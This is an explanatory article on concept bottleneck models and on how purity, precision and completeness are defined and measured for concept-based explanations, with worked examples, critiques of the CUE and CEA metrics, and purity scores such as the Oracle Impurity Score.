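# Purity, precision and completeness as criteria for concept-based explanations

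## How concept-based models work

Concept-based models are machine-learning systems that explain a prediction through properties of the input that people can name. An ordinary neural network that grades knee X-rays gets from pixels to a grade through numbers that mean nothing to a radiologist. A concept-based model first identifies findings such as a bone spur or a narrowed gap between the bones, then derives the grade from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trace the idea to systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals, which were soon less accurate than networks trained directly from input to answer. Their paper, *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the idea its present name. *What’s in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 related papers, over 80 per cent of which deal only with images.

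In this literature, a concept is a property of an input that people can name, and a concept score is the number a model assigns to that concept for one input. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a concept as a function from inputs to the interval from 0 to 1, where 0 means absent, 1 means present and values in between indicate degrees of presence. A model's concept set contains all the concepts it may use. Researchers judge this set by its purity, precision and completeness, and understanding those criteria requires some knowledge of how a model produces and uses concept scores.

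### Two functions in a row

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of two functions. The concept predictor *g* turns an input *x* into a list of concept scores, and the label predictor *f* turns the scores into a label, so the prediction is *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The list of scores is called the "bottleneck" because the input can affect the label only through it.

Koh and colleagues built a concept-based model for knee X-rays, using 36,369 observations of patients who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The model was trained to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts were findings that radiologists already use to assign the grade: bone spurs and hardened bone on the thighbone and shinbone, and narrowing of the joint space, each on the inner and outer sides of the knee. To convert an existing network, they resized one of its layers to ten units, one per concept,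 and added a training penalty for every unit whose output differed from the radiologists' reading.

Suppose a simplified model has only two concepts, "bone spur" and "narrowed joint space", and its label predictor computes the weighted sum grade = 1 × spur + 2 × narrowing. For one X-ray, the concept predictor gives the spur 0.9 and the narrowing 0.2. The predicted grade is 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.3, and a radiologist can see that the spur accounts for most of it.

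### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example contains an input *x*, the true concept values *c* and the true label *y*. Training adjusts a function to minimise a loss, a number that grows with the function's errors. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training with two losses, one for the concepts (L_C) and one for the label (L_Y).

| Training | Concept predictor *g* | Label predictor *f* |
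|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimises L_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) | minimises L_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*), learning from true concept values |
| Sequential | the same, trained first | minimises L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), learning from the scores that *g* produces |
| Joint | trained together with *f* | both minimise L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ L_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) |

In independent training, the label predictor *f* learns from true concept values, but in use it receives imperfect scores from *g*. Sequential training removes this mismatch by letting *f* adapt to the errors of *g*. In joint training, the label loss also shapes the concept scores, and the weight λ controls how much. At λ = 0 nothing ties the scores to the concepts and the model is an ordinary network, while joint training reduces to sequential training when λ is very large.

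On the knee task, the choice of training method made little difference. The root mean squared error, on the 0–3 scale, was 0.435 for the independent model and 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, against 0.441 for a standard network without concept training. Koh and colleagues also trained models to identify 200 bird species from 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and there the bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network. The independent and sequential models misclassified about 24 per cent of the photographs, the joint model 19.9 per cent and the standard network 17.5 per cent. Koh and colleagues attribute the joint model's advantage over the other two bottleneck models to its freedom to modify the concepts to suit the task.

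### Hard and soft concepts

The label predictor can receive either hard or soft concepts. Hard concepts are 0 or 1. Soft concepts are probabilities or other real numbers, including logits, the unbounded values that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. In the knee example, the soft scores 0.9 and 0.2 give a grade of 1.3, and rounding them to 1 and 0 gives a grade of 1. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call a CBM hard only if its two parts were also trained independently.

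Most published CBMs use soft concepts, according to Knab and colleagues. Rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 discards the model's uncertainty, because a narrowing score of 0.45 and one of 0.01 both become 0. But the decimals can also hold information unrelated to the named concept, and a label predictor can learn to use it. Researchers call this problem leakage.

### Interventions

In an intervention, a person corrects a concept score and the model predicts again from the corrected value. If the radiologist recognises the supposed bone spur as an artefact of the image, she changes its score from 0.9 to 0, and the predicted grade falls from 1.3 to 0.4. She does not need to retrain the model or know the right grade, only whether the image shows a spur. The correction changes the model's score, not the knee itself, so correcting the score for swelling could improve the prediction even if swelling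 helps to predict arthritis without causing it.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, presumably because its label predictor had been trained on true values. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when given the true values, because its scores no longer closely matched the concepts. Soft concepts were harder to correct. The joint and sequential bird models passed on logits, and "true" has no obvious value as a logit, so the experimenters substituted the 5th or 95th percentile of the logits from the training data. A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to correction, but its error before any correction was higher, at 22.4 per cent.

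Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, give two reasons for wanting interventions, one of which is decision support, where an expert checks the concepts and the model combines them. They tested this on images of two types of fictional robot that differ in their body parts. A black-box network classified 88 per cent correctly. A CBM with the right concepts rose from 84.5 to 92 per cent when perfect corrections replaced its uncertain scores. With a simulated expert who was right four times in five, it reached only 86 per cent, so the benefit depends heavily on the expert's accuracy.

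The other reason is automation, where the model decides the cases in which it has high confidence and passes the rest to a person. The task was to check completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. With hard-to-read images and a target of 99 per cent accuracy, the CBM decided 59 per cent of boards alone. This rose to 88.5 per cent when people verified the concepts on the boards it had deferred. The black-box network decided about 4 per cent.

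### Where concept sets come from

The oldest source is human annotation. Experts decide which concepts matter, and annotators record the value of each one for every training example. A task with *m* concepts therefore multiplies the annotation cost by *m*, and few such datasets exist. Of 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues examined, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs. Its annotations came from single crowdworkers, not ornithologists, and one worker might call a belly "red" when another would call it "rufous". Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species and giving every bird of that species the same concept values. They then dropped the rare concepts, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

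A cheaper source is a vision-language model, most often CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, of the same length. In training, the encoders receive a batch of *N* images and their *N* texts. The loss rewards similar vectors for the *N* true pairs and dissimilar ones for the *N*² − *N* false pairs. Afterwards anyone can score any word or phrase against any image:

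concept score = image vector · word vector

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If an image has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and "bone spur" has (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A phrase with the vector (0.8, −0.6) would score 0. Real vectors are far longer, but the calculation is the same.

The concept set is then a list of words or phrases, called a concept bank, which a language model can write. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 produce 500 sentences about each class, split them into short phrases and removed the class names. They selected varied phrases that each fitted few classes. CLIP supplied the scores, so only the linear label predictor needed training. Averaged over 11 datasets, the model beat a linear classifier on CLIP's own image vectors when there was one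 training image per class (63.4 against 51.7 per cent) and fell slightly behind it on the full data (85.7 against 87.4 per cent). *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a method for merging similar concepts, still starts from the same product of image and text vectors and leaves both encoders unchanged.

Such a score measures how similar an image is to a concept, which doesn't establish that the concept is present in the image. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared photographs of birds with a given body part visible and photographs of the same species without it visible. The average CLIP scores for the part were 15.58 and 15.61, respectively, on the paper's scale, so the score reflected the species and hardly depended on whether the part was visible.

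Finally, concepts can come from inside a trained model. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) object that nobody can guarantee in advance that CLIP detects the concepts on a list. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each CLIP image vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero, so each image uses few directions. They name each direction after whichever of the 20,000 most frequent English words has the closest CLIP vector. The weights serve as concept scores, from which a linear model predicts the label. The names are guesses, and Rao and colleagues found them less accurate where the nearest word was further from the direction.

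To explain a finished model, according to Kůr and colleagues, an analyst leaves the network unchanged and looks for concepts in its internal activations, either with a probe trained on labelled examples or by discovery. A concept found this way may have no influence on the model's output, whereas in a CBM the label depends on the concept scores by construction.

### AUC, conditional entropy and mutual information

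Much of the research on judging concept sets uses three standard quantities. One is AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three X-rays with a bone spur score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without one score 0.5 and 0.2. The X-ray with the spur scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

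Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If four of eight knees are severe and four are mild, the entropy of the label is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Conditional entropy, written H(*Y*|*C*), is the average uncertainty about the label *Y* that remains once the concept *C* is known. Suppose the concept is joint narrowing, which the radiologist grades as none, slight or marked. The two knees with no narrowing are both mild and the two with marked narrowing are both severe, so no uncertainty remains about those four. The four with slight narrowing are evenly split between mild and severe, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains for each. The average over all eight is H(*Y*|*C*) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

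Mutual information, I(*C*;*Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*C*), is the reduction in uncertainty about the label *Y* from knowing the concept *C*. Here it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits, so knowing the narrowing grade removes half the uncertainty about the label. Mutual information is zero when two quantities are independent, and it can also be computed between two concepts. Unlike AUC, it ignores direction. A score that ranked every healthy knee above every diseased one would have an AUC of 0 but still contain all the information about the disease.

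### What accuracy leaves open

Papers on CBMs usually report task accuracy, which is how well the model predicts the label, and concept accuracy, which is how well the scores match the true concept values on average. A model can have high task accuracy for reasons unrelated to its concepts. When Skirzyński and colleagues used CLIP to label the robots' body parts, a CBM trained on those labels classified 72 per cent of robots correctly. When they replaced its uncertain scores with the true concept values, accuracy fell to 54 per cent, close to chance. The label predictor had been relying on something in the scores other than the body parts.

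Concept accuracy can also overstate how well a model predicts concepts. In the bird data, concepts are absent roughly nine times as often as they are present, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be right about 90 per cent of the time, with an AUC of only 0.5. Task and concept accuracy together also don't determine how much a model will improve when its predicted concepts are corrected. Koh and colleagues found that, for reasons they could not explain, knee models with a linear label predictor gained less from these interventions than models with a non-linear one, although both kinds had similar task and concept accuracy beforehand.

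Concept accuracy also doesn't account for concepts missing from the concept set. In another of the robot experiments, the training images showed six of ten foot shapes, and the concept set included only those six. With every concept corrected, the CBM classified 92 per cent of the robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77 per cent of those with unfamiliar feet. All six foot concepts were correctly marked "absent" for the second group, so the label predictor received no information about whether the feet were pointed or flat.

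## Where the three criteria come from

*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) named purity, precision and completeness together as three problems for concept bottleneck models that take their concept scores from CLIP. All three problems concern the choice of phrases, because CLIP will score any phrase in the concept bank and a badly chosen one goes straight into the explanation.

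### The three definitions

Shang and colleagues call a concept pure if it names one simple element that can combine with others. "Small, black insect with six legs" is not pure, because "small", "black", "insect" and "leg" can together describe the same thing. Simple words are also easier to reuse. "Black" helps to describe a beetle, a crow and a piano, whereas the full phrase describes little besides an ant and cannot capture anything that different classes share.

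A concept is precise if both people and CLIP can recognise it clearly. As a rule of thumb, it should not be markedly harder to recognise than the classes themselves. Shang and colleagues give "amphibians" and "perennial" as examples of words that are too difficult. Someone who is less sure about amphibians than about frogs learns little from being told that an animal is a frog because it is an amphibian. A perennial plant lives for more than two years, which a photograph can't show. CLIP may not have learned what such words mean, and if it hasn't, the concept scores will be wrong.

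Completeness is a property of the whole bank. A complete bank holds as much as possible of the visual information that helps to predict the label. Shang and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a bank directly, because language can't list everything visible in an image. In one of their tests, the model could not distinguish some honeybees from dragonflies, or some hawthorns from peaches, with the initial bank. It classified these images correctly once the bank also contained "nectar" and "rough". Hawthorns have a rougher surface than peaches, and honeybees often gather nectar from the centre of a flower. "Nectar" made the bank more complete, but it is not a very precise concept, because a photograph seldom shows nectar and the score probably reflects the flower.

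To keep concepts pure and precise, Shang and colleagues admitted only nouns and adjectives from scene graphs, records of the objects, attributes and relationships in images. This filter does more to ensure that concepts are single words than that they are recognisable, since "nectar" passed it. For completeness, they built Res-CBM, a model that learns extra vectors for whatever the concept bank lacks and translates them into words.

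### Bears, computers and a television

In the supplement to *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, the same researchers explain the criteria with a drawing. Each concept is a direction in space, and an image's score for that concept is how far the image extends in that direction. With "black" and "furry" as the two axes, two concepts separate four classes (the example counts a brown bear as black):

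| Class | Black | Furry |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | 0 | 1 |
| Brown bear | 1 | 1 |
| Computer | 1 | 0 |
| Air conditioner | 0 | 0 |

Adding the concept "black animal with fur" to a set that already contains "black" and "furry" illustrates impurity. According to Shang and colleagues, the phrase adds no dimension because it combines those two concepts. If its vector is *a* × black + *b* × furry, its score for any image is *a* times the "black" score plus *b* times the "furry" score. A linear label predictor could compute that sum without the added concept.

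A compound phrase is redundant only if its score follows from the scores of its parts, so the argument depends on CLIP placing the phrase in the same plane as the two words. If CLIP instead gave the phrase a high score only when the same animal was both black and furry, that score would help to distinguish a black dog on a white sofa from a white dog on a black sofa. The separate scores for "black" and "furry" might not.

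"Helarctos", the genus of the sun bear, illustrates imprecision. The two dashed lines in the drawing mark different directions that the model might assign to the word. An image vector of length 1 at 45 degrees, halfway between "black" and "furry", scores cos 5° = 0.996 if "Helarctos" lies at 50 degrees, but cos 35° = 0.819 if it lies at 80 degrees. CLIP always produces the same vector for the same word, so the uncertainty is about whether that vector is right. A wrong direction changes the score of every image and can lead to the wrong class.

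The bank becomes incomplete when a fifth class, television, is added to the other four. A television is black and not furry, so it has the same scores as a computer, and no label predictor could use these two concepts to tell them apart. Shang and colleagues add "Internet" as a third axis because a computer has it and a television does not. This is an odd choice by their own standard of precision, since a photograph rarely shows whether a device is online.

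The example also gives a minimum size for a concept bank. Two yes-or-no concepts allow 2² = 4 combinations, so five classes need at least three concepts. In general, *n* classes need at least log₂ *n* concepts, rounded up, which is 4 for ten classes and 7 for a hundred. Shang and colleagues also argue for a maximum, the number of dimensions in a CLIP vector.

### Concept Utilization Efficiency

Shang and colleagues did not measure purity and precision separately. They proposed one number, Concept Utilization Efficiency (CUE), to be read alongside accuracy:

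CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (number of concepts × average letters per concept)

The denominator is the total number of letters in the bank, so CUE is the accuracy per 10,000 letters. Their main comparison includes CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The PCBM models take their concepts from ConceptNet, a database of linked everyday words, and the number before "r" is the number of steps outwards from the class names. A language model writes the concepts for Lf-CBM and for LaBo, the method of *Language in a Bottle*. LaBo uses 10, 20 or 30 concepts per class here. The linear probe is a linear classifier applied directly to CLIP's image vectors, without concepts. The last column comes from the supplement and is based on the number of words instead of letters.

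| Model | Accuracy | Concepts | Average letters | CUE, letters | CUE, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM-1r | 0.8044 | 175 | 9 | 5.11 | 3.48 |
| PCBM-2r | 0.8074 | 383 | 9 | 2.34 | 1.67 |
| PCBM-3r | 0.8208 | 1,058 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Lf-CBM | 0.8677 | 143 | 12 | 5.06 | 2.65 |
| LaBo-10c | 0.8489 | 100 | 27 | 3.14 | 1.91 |
| LaBo-20c | 0.8669 | 200 | 27 | 1.61 | 0.93 |
| LaBo-30c | 0.8752 | 300 | 26 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
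| Res-CBM | 0.8803 | 247 | 7 | 5.09 | 3.51 |
| Linear probe | 0.8858 | none | none | none | none |

PCBM-1r scores 8,044 / (175 × 9) = 5.11, and Res-CBM scores 8,803 / (247 × 7) = 5.09. Shang and colleagues conclude that Res-CBM has the best efficiency, but on CIFAR-10 PCBM-1r scores slightly higher, with a smaller bank and accuracy almost eight percentage points lower.

The lead means little, because the published values use average lengths rounded to whole letters. If the average for PCBM-1r were 9.1 instead of 9, its CUE would be 5.05 and the order would reverse. The near tie is more informative, because the two CUE values differ by only 0.3 per cent even though one model misclassifies about 20 per cent of the images and the other 12 per cent.

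This happens because bank size varies much more than accuracy. Across the eight concept-based models, accuracy ranges from 0.80 to 0.88, while the total number of letters ranges from 1,575 to 9,522. Ranking the models by CUE gives the same order as ranking them by total letters, except that Lf-CBM and Res-CBM change places. CLIP can classify the images without any training by comparing each one with the ten class names, and it gets 67.96 per cent right. If those names counted as the concept bank, their 50 letters would give a CUE of 6,796 / 50 = 136, more than 26 times the highest value in the table, even though the explanations would only restate the class, as in "this is a cat because it looks like a cat".

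On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM does lead in both accuracy and CUE, with 0.6791 and 2.54 against 0.5379 and 1.36 for PCBM-1r. The published CUE corresponds to a bank of 382 concepts. The table lists 387, which would give 2.51, but the ranking is the same either way.

#### What the letters stand for

In the supplement, Shang and colleagues explain that they use letter count as a proxy for both purity and precision. Without it, "green leaf" would count as one concept and look more concise than "green" and "leaf". Letter count is also supposed to favour words that CLIP handles well, because common words such as "dog" tend to be shorter than rare ones such as "canidae".

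Letter count has some basis as a measure of purity. "Small, black insect with six legs" has 27 letters, the same as the average LaBo concept in two of the three versions. But it is a weak measure of precision. "Television" has ten letters and "Helarctos" nine, so the household object counts as the harder concept. Writing "TV" instead of "television" reduces the count from ten to two without changing the concept. Since one count serves for both criteria, readers also can't tell from a high average whether the phrases are compound or merely obscure.

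Counting words removes the penalty for long single words. It puts Res-CBM ahead of PCBM-1r on CIFAR-10, at 3.5072 against 3.4823, and moves Lf-CBM from a close third to a distant third. These values fit a multiplier of 1,000 rather than 10,000. If so, concepts average about 1.02 words for Res-CBM, 1.32 for PCBM-1r and 2.29 for Lf-CBM. Word count is arguably a better proxy for purity, but it can't detect imprecision in a single word, since "dog" and "canidae" both count as one.

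The proxy for completeness is how close a model's accuracy comes to that of the linear probe. Res-CBM falls short by 0.55 percentage points, LaBo-30c by 1.06 and PCBM-1r by 8.14. The comparison is reasonable because the probe shows how much a linear classifier can get from the same image vectors. But leakage can also narrow the gap, so a small gap shows that the scores are sufficient for the task without showing that the named concepts are.

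#### Later versions

*PCBEAR* (2025), a method for recognising actions in video, explains its predictions through body poses. Because a pose has no letters to count, its version of CUE sets the average length to 1. This reduces CUE to accuracy divided by the number of concepts, with no term for purity or precision.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that CUE has no clear upper bound and is sensitive to the formatting of the text. They propose Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA):

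CEA = accuracy / (log*ₖ* *m*)^β

Here *m* is the number of concepts and *k* is the minimum number of yes-or-no concepts for the task, log₂ of the number of classes rounded up. The exponent β controls the penalty for a large bank, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.25. For ten classes *k* is 4, so the figures in the table above give PCBM-1r a CEA of 0.8044 / 3.73^0.25 = 0.58 and Res-CBM 0.8803 / 3.97^0.25 = 0.62. The more accurate model now leads clearly, because the logarithm and the small exponent soften the penalty for size. However, CEA brings back the problem that letter count was meant to solve, because "green leaf" counts as one concept and is penalised less than "green" and "leaf", which count as two.

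### Other meanings of the same words

Other researchers use the terms purity, precision and completeness for different quantities, so a purity of 0.9 in one paper may not be comparable to a purity of 0.9 in another.

#### Purity

Shang and colleagues treat purity, also called atomicity, as a property of the phrase. Most other definitions concern whether the concept score responds only to its own concept.

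Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, altered a layer of an image network so that each concept had its own axis. They measured an axis's purity as the AUC for ranking images of its concept above images of 79 other concepts. An airplane axis that ranked every airplane first would score 1, the maximum, even if it sorted the remaining images by some other concept, with birds ahead of beds.

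*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) addresses that weakness by also computing the AUC of each score for the other concepts. A pure score should do no better than chance on those, with an AUC of about 0.5. In the paper's experiments, these AUCs all exceeded 0.6.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for CBMs, defines purity as each true concept's agreement with its best-matching score minus its agreement with the second best, averaged over all concepts. If "black wing" has an agreement of 0.8 with its own score and 0.7 with the score for "black tail", it contributes only 0.1 to the average.

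For networks that process graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, purity can be measured as a distance. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) treats a cluster of nodes with similar activations as a concept and draws each node with its neighbours. Purity is the number of edits needed to turn one drawing in the cluster into another, so the best value is 0. *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same measure. The user chooses how many steps of the neighbourhood to draw, so a cluster's purity can change even if the model and the cluster don't.

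*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) assesses written descriptions of features, which are internal units of a language model. A feature is pure if it responds strongly only to texts that fit its description. To measure this, *FADE* ranks texts by how strongly the feature responds and computes average precision. At each text that fits, it calculates the share of texts up to that rank that fit, then averages these shares. If only the first and third texts fit, the shares are 1 and ⅔, and the score is 0.83. A feature that responds to two unrelated topics can still score well if its description names both, though that description would be impure by Shang and colleagues' definition.

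#### Precision

In statistics, precision is the share of positive answers that are correct, or TP/(TP+FP). *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) applies this measure to CBMs. If a model marks five concepts as active in an image and the image contains four of them, its precision is 0.8. The measure ignores concepts that the model overlooked, which suits the paper's aim of allowing short, selective descriptions. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the concepts. A model that always identified Helarctos correctly would have perfect statistical precision for that concept, though few people could follow the explanation.

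#### Completeness

Magister and colleagues use completeness in nearly the same sense as Shang and colleagues. They train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from the assigned concept alone, and its accuracy is the completeness score. The average score over their datasets was 0.753.

Alshami and colleagues measure what they call output completeness. They rank concepts by how much each contributes to the model's output for the true class, then remove them in that order, or start with none and restore them. A model scores well if its performance drops quickly as concepts are removed and recovers quickly as they are restored. The measure therefore favors models that rely on a few concepts. A model that spread the same information evenly over fifty concepts would score lower, even if its accuracy with all fifty was identical.

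Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, apply both completeness and purity to individual concepts. Their model, BotCL, discovers concepts without labels and marks the region of the image where it finds each one. They tested it on artificial images in which combinations of five shapes determine the classes. The supplement to *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* defines the coverage of a shape as the fraction of images containing it in which the concept's region takes in more than 90 per cent of the shape's area. After matching each shape to a concept, Wang and colleagues compute two averages:

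- completeness = the concept's coverage of its own shape
- purity = the concept's coverage of its own shape / the sum of its coverage of all five shapes

Suppose a concept covers its own shape in 90 per cent of the relevant images, a second shape in 30 per cent and the others in none. Its completeness is 0.9 and its purity is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. A concept whose region always filled the whole image would have a completeness of 1 but a purity of only 0.2.

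With 15 concepts, BotCL had a completeness of 0.925 and a purity of 0.744. Concepts from k-means, a standard clustering method, were purer (0.978) but less complete (0.816). Classification accuracy was 0.998 with BotCL's concepts and 0.747 with those from k-means. Wang and colleagues attribute BotCL's lower purity to its tendency to use the same concept for more than one shape.

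## Purity: one idea per concept and nothing else in its score

A concept can be pure in two senses. Its phrase can name one simple idea, as "black" does and "black animal with fur" does not. Its score can also be pure, which means that the score tells no more about other concepts than the true value of its own concept would. Neither kind of purity guarantees the other, as these invented scores for the bears and appliances show:

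| Class | Score for "black" | Score for "black animal with fur" |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brown bear | 0.97 | 1 |
| Computer | 0.92 | 0 |
| Air conditioner | 0.03 | 0 |

"Black" is a simple phrase, and its scores are accurate, with both black classes above 0.9 and the other two below 0.1. But the scores also encode whether a class is furry, because a furry class scores 0.05 higher than a non-furry class of the same colour. A label predictor that learned the four values could identify every class from this score alone.

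"Black animal with fur" is a compound phrase, but its score always equals the true value of the concept. The score contains some information about colour, since it separates the two black classes from the others with an AUC of 0.75. The concept's true value would give the same AUC, so the score contains no extra information about colour.

Anyone can judge the purity of a phrase by reading it, but judging the purity of a score requires the model's scores and the true values of the other concepts for the same inputs. Most research on measuring purity therefore concerns scores.

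### Why pure scores can be correlated

One apparent test of purity is whether the concept scores are uncorrelated. It comes from disentanglement learning, which tries to recover the separate factors behind a dataset, such as the shape, size and position of an object in a picture. Its methods usually assume that these factors are independent, so a correlation between two outputs suggests that the model has mixed up the factors.

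Named concepts are often correlated in reality. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) point out in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* that birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, and patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices. Accurate scores for such concepts must therefore be correlated too.

Suppose that 50 of 100 birds have grey wings. Of these, 45 also have grey tails, as do 5 of the other 50. Both scores are yes or no, and the wing score is always right. If the tail score must be uncorrelated with the wing score, it has to mark the same number of birds as grey-tailed in both groups, for example 25 in each. It can then be right about at most 30 of the grey-winged birds (25 with grey tails and 5 without) and 30 of the others (5 with grey tails and 25 without). The requirement limits the tail score to 60 correct answers out of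 100.

A lack of correlation doesn't guarantee purity either. In the table above, the correlation between the "black" score and the true value of "furry" is only 0.06, yet the score determines both concepts. Correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it barely reflects the information about fur, which is in small differences at both ends of the scale.

Models can also miss real links between concepts. Raman and colleagues tested a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. They used pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour. Since a digit and its colour always occurred together, their vectors should have been each other's nearest neighbours, but this was true for only 87 per cent of the concepts.

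### The purity matrix and the Oracle Impurity Score

A better test compares the scores with the true concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, call a concept's score pure if it predicts the other concepts about as well as the concept's true value does. They measure this with a purity matrix, with one row for each score and one column for each true concept.

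They train a small neural network to predict the true value of concept *j* from score *i* alone, using 80 per cent of the test data. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the network's AUC on the remaining 20 per cent. Diagonal entries show how well each score predicts its own concept, and off-diagonal entries show how well it predicts the other concepts. An AUC computed directly from the scores would miss some of this information. For example, the "black" scores in the table rank the furry classes above the non-furry ones with an AUC of only 0.75, but a network that learned the four values could reach 1.

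The researchers then compute a second matrix, the oracle matrix, from the true concept values instead of the scores. Its diagonal entries are all 1. Its other entries are 0.5 for independent concepts and higher for correlated ones, for example 0.9 for the grey wings and tails above. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) measures the distance between the two matrices:

OIS = (2/*k*) × √(sum of the squared differences between matching entries)

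Here *k* is the number of concepts. Two matching entries can differ by at most 0.5, so the square root is at most *k*/2 and the OIS lies between 0 and 1. An OIS of 0 means the scores are exactly as informative about every concept as the true values are.

For two independent concepts, the oracle matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. If each score predicts its own concept perfectly but also predicts the other with an AUC of 0.7, the two off-diagonal entries for the scores are each 0.2 higher than the oracle's. The OIS is (2/2) × √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28.

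Another model's scores contain nothing about each other's concepts but are often wrong about their own. The diagonal entries of its purity matrix are 0.8 and the others are 0.5, so two entries are 0.2 too low. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so the OIS is again 0.28. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intended the score to cover missing information as well as information that should not be there. An OIS alone therefore can't distinguish impurity from inaccuracy, although the purity matrix can.

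An isolated problem also has little effect on the OIS when there are many concepts. If the score for one of the 112 bird concepts perfectly predicted one other, independent concept, and everything else were ideal, the OIS would be 2 × 0.5 / 112 = 0.009. Filling in a matrix of that size requires training 112² = 12,544 small networks.

### The Niche Impurity Score

The OIS evaluates one score at a time, but information about a concept can be spread over several scores. Two scores might each be useless for predicting whether an animal is furry, even though the difference between them predicts it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the Niche Impurity Score (NIS) to detect such cases.

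The niche impurity score (NIS) is based on each concept's niche, which is the set of scores whose absolute correlation with the concept's true value exceeds a threshold β. A small neural network predicts the concept from the remaining scores, with the niche hidden, and the AUC measures how well it does so. The NIS averages these AUCs over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A value of 0.5 is supposed to mean that the scores outside a concept's niche contain no information about it, and a value of 1 that they determine it completely.

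Unlike the OIS, the NIS doesn't subtract how well the true concepts predict each other, so correlated concepts can raise it even when the scores are perfect. Inaccurate scores can raise it too. Suppose two independent concepts are each present in half the images, and their hard scores are right 85 per cent of the time. Each score has a correlation of 0.7 with its own concept and an AUC of 0.85. For thresholds below 0.7, only the other concept's score is outside the niche, and the AUC is 0.5. Above 0.7, the concept's own score is outside too, and the AUC rises to 0.85. The NIS is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.605, although neither score contains any information about the other concept.

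### A code hidden in the decimals

To test both scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues generated 3,000 vectors of five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts. They made a pure version by replacing each 1 with a random number between 0.95 and 1 and each 0 with a random number between 0 and 0.05.

The impure version uses the same two bands but divides each into 16 intervals, one for every combination of the other four concepts. Each score is drawn from the interval that matches the actual combination. Both versions are perfectly accurate when rounded to 0 or 1, but a single score in the impure version reveals all five concepts.

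The OIS rose from 4.7 per cent for the pure version to 22.6 per cent for the impure one, and the NIS rose from 66.3 to 72.4 per cent. The mutual information gap, a standard disentanglement metric, was 99.93 per cent for both. It measures how much more information the most informative score contains about a concept than the second most informative, so it should have collapsed for the impure version, where every score revealed every concept. Three other disentanglement metrics changed by less than half a percentage point.

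Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that the estimate of mutual information, which used a histogram with 20 bins, was at fault. If the bins divide the range from 0 to 1 equally, each is 0.05 wide, the same width as the band that holds the code. All 16 intervals then fall into the same bin, so the histogram does not capture the code.

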